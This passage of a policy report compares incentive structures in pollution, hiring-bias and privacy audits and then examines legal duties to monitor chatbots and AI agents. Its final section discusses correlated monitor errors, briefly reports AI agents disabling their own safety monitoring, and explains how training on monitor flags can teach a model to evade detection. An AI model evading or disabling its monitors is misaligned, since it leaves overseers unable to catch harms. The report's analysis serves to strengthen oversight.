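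The plants got all four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants can still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor even when someone repeats some of the readings.

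In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. India's national Environment Audit Rules also require random assignment. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* reports that the rules took effect on 29 August 2025.

### What carries over to software

A regulator could assign auditors to platforms at random and pay them from a common fund, much as in Gujarat. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, where the colleges could sample the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. To check an audit of a filter, a second team would have to judge a random sample of the same posts without seeing the first team's answers. The platform would need to keep the posts, the filter's decisions and a record of the software version, because the filter might change before the second team arrived.

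Paying auditors for accuracy is also less straightforward for automated enforcement than for pollution. Two laboratories should get similar results from the same waste water, but two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a video is a parody. If auditors earned more for agreeing with a second team, they might try to guess its opinion. This would be a smaller problem for checks on exact hash matching or on whether a blocked address hosts a lawful shop.

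Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, but few firms have the staff to examine a large platform. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign an auditor for longer than a year when the auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would also make sense for a complicated moderation system, though they give the auditor and client more time to become close.

The largest difference is that the pollution board could act on a truthful report, because it had legal limits to enforce and could have a plant's electricity cut off. Most laws on mandated filters set no maximum error rate, so an honest auditor could report a very high one without the company being penalized. The Gujarat results suggest that better audits would make the figures more truthful, but that companies might not reduce their errors much unless bad figures had consequences for them.

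### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers certain automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Every year an independent auditor must test the tool for differences by race and sex, and the employer must post a summary on its website. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, and then:

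impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, though it may be breaking other laws.

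For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about a tool.

The study could not establish that these numbers reflect mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for instance because the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers can therefore use the same product and only one be covered, and each employer decides for itself whether it is. An employer whose audit can't be found may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool, give the tool's score less weight, or have posted the report where nobody finds it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for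 this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't.

Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said the law had led it to avoid using its automated tools for jobs in New York, but nobody knows whether this made its hiring fairer.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit, because the fine for a missing audit is at most $1,500 a day, while a bad ratio on a public website can become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more.

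### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because one report can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to count an audit in the 53%. It also shows that a bad result does not always prevent publication.

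Missing data make many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those applicants out of the calculation. Suppose that in the example above another 50 people had applied without stating their sex, and all were women. If the tool rejected all 50, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the women's rate would be 90 out of 150, the highest of any group. Their ratio would then be 1, and the men's would fall to 0.83.

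Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits. In the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%, so the audits could still have missed many disparities.

Other audits revealed little about the employers that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several companies that use the same tool, so a company's audit may include little or no data on its own applicants. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same analyses.

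About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually show little difference between large groups, however biased the real tool is.

Much of this was legal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reports that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the system and what evidence to collect. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also identify data reliability and the choice of measures as problems. They have a commercial interest because they work for an audit firm that has built a compliance tool for this law, but their concerns match those of the independent researchers.

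### How the city checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. By September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Few complaints were likely because rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The department had examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never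 reached the department.

The 17 possible violations have not been proven, but the department found only one in the same documents, which suggests that it had barely checked them. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised, among other things, to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

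The Comptroller repeated the regulator's work, much as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat. Without the Comptroller's check, people could have taken the regulator's single finding as evidence that nearly everyone who published an audit had done it properly.

### The privacy assessments of Facebook

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years, according to *FOIA Cases*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) did the assessments.

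PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users in the two years to February 2017. EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report, pointed out that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already harvested the personal data of 87 million users when PwC wrote it. The harvesting became a public scandal only in March 2018.

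PwC could miss this partly because its task was to assess whether Facebook had a privacy programme with working controls, not to trace where users' data had gone. It also relied on Facebook's public policies for app developers, which made a leak even harder to notice because those policies didn't show whether developers had followed them.

Google's case was similar. In 2012 PwC reported that Google had a comprehensive privacy programme. The FTC took action against Google less than a year after the company signed its settlement, because *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that neither the Google case nor the renewed Facebook investigation started from an assessor's finding. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau,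 told MLex that with hindsight "we probably would write them differently".

PwC became more critical of Facebook in 2019. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC criticised, among other things, how Facebook had managed its employees' privacy training. By then the FTC had reopened its investigation, so PwC could expect the regulator to read its report closely. PwC's shift resembles the way the Gujarat auditors reported differently under different rules, although Facebook's practices may also have changed.

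A new settlement in 2019 kept outside assessments but changed the oversight around them. The assessor must identify gaps in the programme and report after the first six months, then every two years. A committee of independent board members monitors privacy, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance every quarter, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Facebook still hires the assessor, although *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021), written on Facebook's behalf, explains that the FTC approves the choice.

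The first assessment, which Facebook sent to the FTC in July 2021, was more critical of the company than PwC's earlier reports. The assessor recognised Facebook's commitment to rebuilding its programme but found that "substantial" shortfalls remained. The public cannot judge how serious they were because the released copy of the 230-page report was redacted, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Protti wrote that the settlement had improved "virtually every aspect" of Facebook's approach to privacy. Finding more gaps is some evidence that the assessment was better, but it doesn't establish that users' data became safer.

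### How the auditors' incentives compare

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, trial | Local Law 144 | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Plant | Random draw | Employer or software vendor | Facebook, with FTC approval under the 2019 settlement |
| Who pays | Plant | Central pool | Usually the employer or vendor | Facebook |
| Access to raw data | Auditor can take samples | Auditor takes samples; others repeat 20% of readings | Depends on what employer and vendor supply | PwC used public policies to assess oversight of apps |
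| Standard | Legal pollution limits | The same limits | None for the ratios | A privacy programme with effective controls |
| Publication | Report to regulator | Report to regulator | Summary on employer's website | Report to FTC, redacted for the public |
| Consequence of a bad result | Fine, closure or loss of utilities | The same, with lower pay for inaccurate auditors | None under this law, but possible lawsuits | Possible FTC action |

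Access to data alone did not produce honest reports. Auditors under Gujarat's old system could take measurements at the chimney themselves, yet many of their figures were false. Wright and colleagues note that in New York, by contrast, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's model and training data, so even an auditor with good incentives may be unable to investigate a suspicious result.

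Publication did not seem decisive either. The Gujarat trial improved reports that went to a regulator, while New York's publication requirement gave employers with bad results a reason to hide them. The industries differ and only Gujarat had a randomised comparison, so the contrast is suggestive at most. One possible explanation is that publication works poorly when the company decides whether it has anything to publish.

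Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them in one public collection. They found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. A central collection would preserve the old figures, but the agency would still miss employers that wrongly decide the law doesn't cover them, unless it could also ask those employers what software they use and how.

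The Digital Services Act already has a clearer scope, because it specifies which large platforms need an audit, but those platforms also hire their own auditors. Neither they nor Meta, in the Guidehouse reviews, faces anything like Gujarat's random assignment of auditors.

### The case against heavy audit duties

Cost is the most common objection. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. An audit of a large moderation system would cost much more, and a fixed fee would burden small services most. Ofcom dropped independent tests of detection software partly because it feared they would deter applicants. But the colleges in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings, and the possibility of a visit may have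 been enough to make auditors more careful. Checking a small random sample thoroughly can be cheaper than a long review of policies.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues, who favour compulsory audits, accept that competitors could misuse details of a platform's data or algorithms. They propose several levels of access, so that a regulator sees more than the public. Tiered access meets the objection fairly well for error rates, which a company can publish without revealing how its software works, but less well for the reasons behind a failure. Those reasons may be what the public most needs to know, as with the redacted Facebook assessment.

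Better audits can require more personal data. Requiring applicants to state their race and sex could supply New York's missing figures, but Wright and colleagues cite research finding that such disclosures can themselves lead to discrimination. Employers could give the answers only to the auditor, not to recruiters, but this would still create a sensitive database. To audit filters that scan private messages, the second team of reviewers would have to read some of those messages.

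Bloch-Wehba and colleagues also warn that governments can use oversight of platforms against dissent, citing Russia's internet regulation. An auditor with access to a filter's reference list could check that it contains only unlawful material, but a government that controlled the auditor could use that access to press for additions to the list.

The New York and Facebook cases best support the objection that audits can give false assurance. One vendor of hiring software wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor passed tools even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. Regulators can be misled too. According to EPIC, FTC commissioners had said that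 the 2011 settlement protected the privacy of hundreds of millions of Facebook users. A regulator that trusts a favourable report may stop looking for problems, so a poor audit can leave users worse off than no audit.

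## Legal duties to monitor AI systems with AI

Most of the filters described so far check what people upload, send or try to open. Courts and legislatures have begun to require similar checks on what AI systems write and draw. Nobody can read every reply from a popular chatbot, so a duty to prevent certain replies is in practice a duty to run a monitor. A monitor is software that examines another system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks violations, and it is often an AI model itself.

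### Song lyrics from Claude

In October 2023 a group of music publishers sued the AI company Anthropic, alleging that its chatbot Claude reproduced their song lyrics without a licence. They asked the court to order Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards, or "guardrails", during the case. Anthropic agreed, and in January 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California made the agreement binding in *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion*. The law firm Pillsbury describes the result as a partial injunction.

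Anthropic has to keep the guardrails on its current models and apply them consistently to new ones. It may change them if the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". Few orders address drift in a system's performance, as this one does. But the agreement does not require anyone to measure the guardrails' efficacy at the start, and without that measurement nobody can tell whether it has fallen. If the guardrails stopped 98% of attempts to obtain lyrics in January 2025 and 95% with a later model, the share of attempts that succeed would be two and a half times as large.

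The publishers do the checking and can write to Anthropic whenever they find lyrics getting through. Anthropic then has to investigate and either explain when and how it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can also go back to the judge. They have a strong incentive to look for misses, and they can test Claude from outside, as researchers tested YouTube's copyright matcher.

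The publishers have no reason to look for false positives, such as a refusal to quote two lines for a review or to print a hymn that is out of copyright. Anthropic does not have to publish anything about false positives or false negatives. The complaint procedure lasts only as long as the lawsuit. The case was still going on in October 2025, when Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025) reported that the court had let the publishers pursue a claim that Anthropic profits from its users' infringement.

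### Chatbots that must detect suicidal thoughts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like replies and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. An operator may not offer such a chatbot without "a protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The operator must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation".

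New York requires "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation" (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Neither state sets a maximum error rate for this detection or requires an outside test of it.

It is also unclear what the detector should find. Nearly a dozen states have such laws, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Hanson notes that the laws do not define "evidence-based" or "suicidal ideation". Language models respond fairly well when a user states suicidal intent outright, but inconsistently to vaguer messages. In one test, a user wrote "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it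 would happen". The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis contacts.

California operators must publish their protocol. From July 2027 they must also report their number of crisis referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the figures. Readers can learn very little about a detector's accuracy from a referral count. Suppose 1,000 users express suicidal thoughts on each of two services. One detector finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 100 other people, while the other finds 300 and wrongly flags 700. Both companies would report 1,000 referrals. The law also allows the report to contain "only the information listed", so a company that had measured its errors would have to publish them elsewhere.

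An earlier version of the bill required counts of how often users showed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, according to the California Legislature's analysis. A committee of the California State Assembly wrote that it also required regular audits by an independent third party, with a summary of the findings on the operator's website. The final law requires neither the counts nor the audits. The loss of the audits may matter less than it seems, because they were to check compliance with the bill, which set no accuracy standard. BDO's audit of X showed how an auditor can confirm compliance without testing an error figure.

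California relies partly on lawsuits for enforcement. Anyone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. The family of a user whose messages the detector missed might well sue, but a user who got an unnecessary hotline number has hardly been injured. Operators therefore have a reason to flag too much. That bias is sensible as long as a flag only produces a hotline number, but it is harder to defend if a flag leads an employee to read the conversation or call the police, as has happened with school monitoring software.

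### The EU's ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban, which covers tools built to make such material. It also covers general image generators if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards to prevent it reliably.

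The preamble gives examples of these safeguards, such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, screening prompts, running a classifier on the finished images, looking for abusive users and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs test results, which is more than California or New York requires. But the text does not specify how large a reduction is sufficient. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament had earlier wanted to exempt systems with "effective safety measures", a phrase that was no more precise.

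A classifier can't determine consent from a picture, so the simplest way to comply with the ban is to block every realistic nude image of what looks like a real person. That would also block material the ban deliberately leaves lawful, such as medical simulations and pictures whose subjects consented.

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the EU ban on AI "nudification" apps. The AI Office is generally responsible when one company makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, and it can demand information and carry out inspections. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and anyone can complain, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

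If an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the authorities start from the company's risk assessment and its yearly audit under the Digital Services Act. Those audits have so far been a weak check on error rates, but the AI Office can still open its own investigation.

The ban does not require providers to publish how often their safeguards fail or how many lawful pictures they block. In April, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) called for "continuous monitoring and reporting mechanisms". The final text requires providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, which is only part of what the group asked for.

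*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. Those sites exist to make the banned pictures, so their continued availability is an enforcement problem and doesn't show how well the safeguards on ordinary image generators work.

### What is known about AI monitors

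These duties concern text and pictures. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as running code or changing files, need monitors that can judge actions, and the companies that build agents already run such monitors. However, Lindsey (2026) stated in December, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, that monitors that read a model's internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. ABC News (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that OpenAI had disclosed two cases of agents weakening its safety monitoring.

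A second monitor can catch violations that an unreliable first one misses, but it helps less when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each monitor misses 10% of violations, so the first misses 1,000 out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, the second catches 900 of those 1,000, and 100 get past both. If the second instead misses 60% of what the first misses, it catches only 400, and 600 get past both.

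Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the monitors' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With two miss rates of 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The table applies it to several correlations, including two averages that the researchers measured:

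| Correlation between errors | Missed by both | Out of 10,000 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 100 |
| 0.26 (measured, models from different families) | 3.3% | about 330 |
| 0.36 (measured, models from the same family) | 4.2% | about 420 |
| 0.56 (the example above) | 6% | 600 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10% | 1,000 |

To measure these correlations, Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims from five datasets. They took each model's verdict from its written answer and also from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. In their written answers, two models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time. With probes this fell to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. Using probes can therefore make a monitor more accurate without making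 its errors more independent of other models' errors.

Choosing models from different families did not help much either. It reduced the correlation, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. For individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A regulator would learn far more by testing a particular pair of monitors together than by requiring them to come from different suppliers.

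Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found shared errors in a larger study of multiple-choice tests, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In both sets, models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

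*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion about capability with a different measure of similarity. It found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend. If the trend continues, people who rely on AI monitors will have the most trouble spotting the mistakes that the monitors also make.

None of these studies tested a company's actual monitor on an agent's work, and judging whether a sentence is true is simpler than judging whether a long series of actions was harmful, so the percentages should not be applied directly to deployed systems. They are still good evidence against assuming independence, which can make an audit badly wrong.

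Take the 10,000 violations again, with 600 missed by both monitors. Each monitor catches 9,000. Together they catch 8,600 of the same ones, and each catches 400 that the other misses. An auditor who knows only these catches might estimate the remainder with a standard method that assumes independent errors:

estimated number missed by both = (400 × 400) / 8,600 ≈ 19

The true number is 600. This estimate becomes more reassuring the more often the two monitors overlap, whether because both are good or because both miss the same things.

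Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no human labels. They give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, and two models that both do so share that mistake. The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. The method can prove that some shared errors exist, but human reviewers have to find the rest.

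### Which lessons carry over

Testing before an order carries over well to AI monitors. In some respects it is easier than for the tools that Ofcom accredits, because testers can invent conversations or stage agent tasks without handling illegal files. CSAM is the exception, and the preamble to the EU ban allows testing with it only where national law provides a defence.

A useful test would include harmless cases that are hard to tell from violations, such as a novelist writing a suicide scene or a nurse asking about overdoses. It would also run all of a company's monitors on the same violations. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, so testing each monitor alone cannot show how well they work together.

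After deployment, someone has to sample the actions that the monitors did not flag. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 10,000 of them violations, and both monitors miss 600 of those violations. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged actions would contain about three of the 600. People would have to judge the sample, because a third AI model might miss the same violations. Stratified sampling by classifier score, as proposed for the Digital Services Act, would save less work here, because violations that the classifier also misses would end up in the largest, least suspicious group.

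Retesting matters more for an AI monitor than for a web filter, because an update to either the monitor or the system it checks can change the error rate. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades others, it overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones, because it marks their correct answers as wrong. A company that upgrades its chatbot but keeps the old monitor could therefore see more false alarms. New kinds of content can also lead to more errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find shared errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it had not seen.

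As with filters, an auditor also needs the underlying records. For agents working inside a company, this mostly raises confidentiality concerns, but for companion chatbots it means letting strangers read some of the most private things people write. Hanson points out that a conclusion about somebody's mental state can count as protected health data under some state laws, such as Washington's. She also warns that if users can withdraw consent, the data left for development may exclude the people most at risk. An audit sample could be skewed in the same way. Having clinicians whom the operator did not choose read a small sample with names removed would reduce the privacy problem and avoid the conflict of interest that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat.

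Appeals work less well for AI agents. A user can object when a chatbot refuses a request, but a person harmed by an agent's unnoticed mistake may never learn that an agent was involved. It also matters who decides the appeal. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to invite the top quarter of applicants to interview. About 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 firms, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates for any firm, but the result suggests that having a second model review the first one's refusals may not be an independent appeal.

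Italy's experience with blocked addresses is a good argument for ending individual blocks automatically. An AI monitor's approval should likewise expire after a set time or a major update, but the duty to monitor should continue. Otherwise, users would lose protection whenever a retest ran late.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Concentrix could check NCMEC's hash list entry by entry, but an AI monitor has no such list. Comparing the monitor's instructions with the legal order helps an auditor detect scope creep. However, the same instructions can produce different flags after a model update, so the auditor also has to check what the monitor flags.

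The correct classification is often disputable, as it is for parodies. Two clinicians may disagree about how to classify a sad message, and two engineers about whether an agent that deleted a file was doing its task or exceeding its instructions. If reviewers disagree about 15 in 100 ambiguous messages, a claimed error rate of 1% on those messages means little. Auditors could publish the reviewers' rate of disagreement beside the monitor's error rate, so that readers can judge how precise the error rate is.

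Pirates and spammers alter their material to get past filters, but an AI model can itself change in response to its monitor, even if nobody intends it to. If a developer uses the monitor's flags in training, the training rewards both harmless behaviour and harmful behaviour that the monitor fails to flag. The number of flags would fall whether the model became less harmful or only better at avoiding detection. As with Meta's housing adverts, a company could then meet its target without achieving the purpose behind it. Keeping one test out of the developers' training process would help to show whether the model's behaviour had improved.

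One company often supplies both the model and its monitor, as Anthropic does under the lyrics agreement. YouTube also runs its own copyright matcher, but it checks songs that other people made. A model and monitor from the same developer may share training data and therefore mistakes, and the same managers decide how much to spend on finding those mistakes. Using an outside supplier for the monitor would remove the shared control over spending more reliably than the shared mistakes.

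### The case for requiring monitors anyway

A monitor that catches 90% of violations is better than the realistic alternative for most chatbots and agents, which is no monitoring. Even when their errors overlap heavily, the two monitors in the example stop 9,400 of 10,000 violations. If a false alarm does little harm and a miss can lead to a death, as with showing someone a hotline number, it would be wrong to wait for a detector that clinicians consider fully reliable.

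A legal duty also makes it harder for a company to weaken its monitor for commercial reasons. Monitoring costs money and annoys users with needless refusals, so a company under competitive pressure may be tempted to cut back. The lyrics agreement stops Anthropic from openly weakening its guardrails, although it does not provide for measuring them. A legislature that requires a monitor can also require error figures, which would supply evidence that is now missing.

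The best argument against a mandate is that it can give a company with a poor monitor a legal defence. The company could point to its approved software after a serious failure, and customers might trust an agent more than they should because the law requires monitoring. A mandate also poses a risk to smaller developers. AlgorithmWatch, which supported the nudification ban, warned against endangering open-source AI through overregulation, and a developer that releases a model for others to run cannot control whether they keep its monitor switched on.

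These objections count against some mandates much more than others. The EU's test of adequacy refers to the state of the art, so a provider cannot rely forever on software that was good in 2026. A law could state that running a monitor does not excuse a failure that the company could have found by sampling. The consequences of a flag should depend on how precise the monitor is. A flag from an imprecise monitor can reasonably cause a hotline number to be shown or pause an agent until an employee has looked, but should not by itself close an account or send a report to the police.

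California could apply much of this without creating a new institution. Its Office of Suicide Prevention is already due to collect an annual report from every operator. If the legislature restored the independent audit and had clinicians judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, the office could publish estimates of missed cases and false alarms alongside the referral counts.
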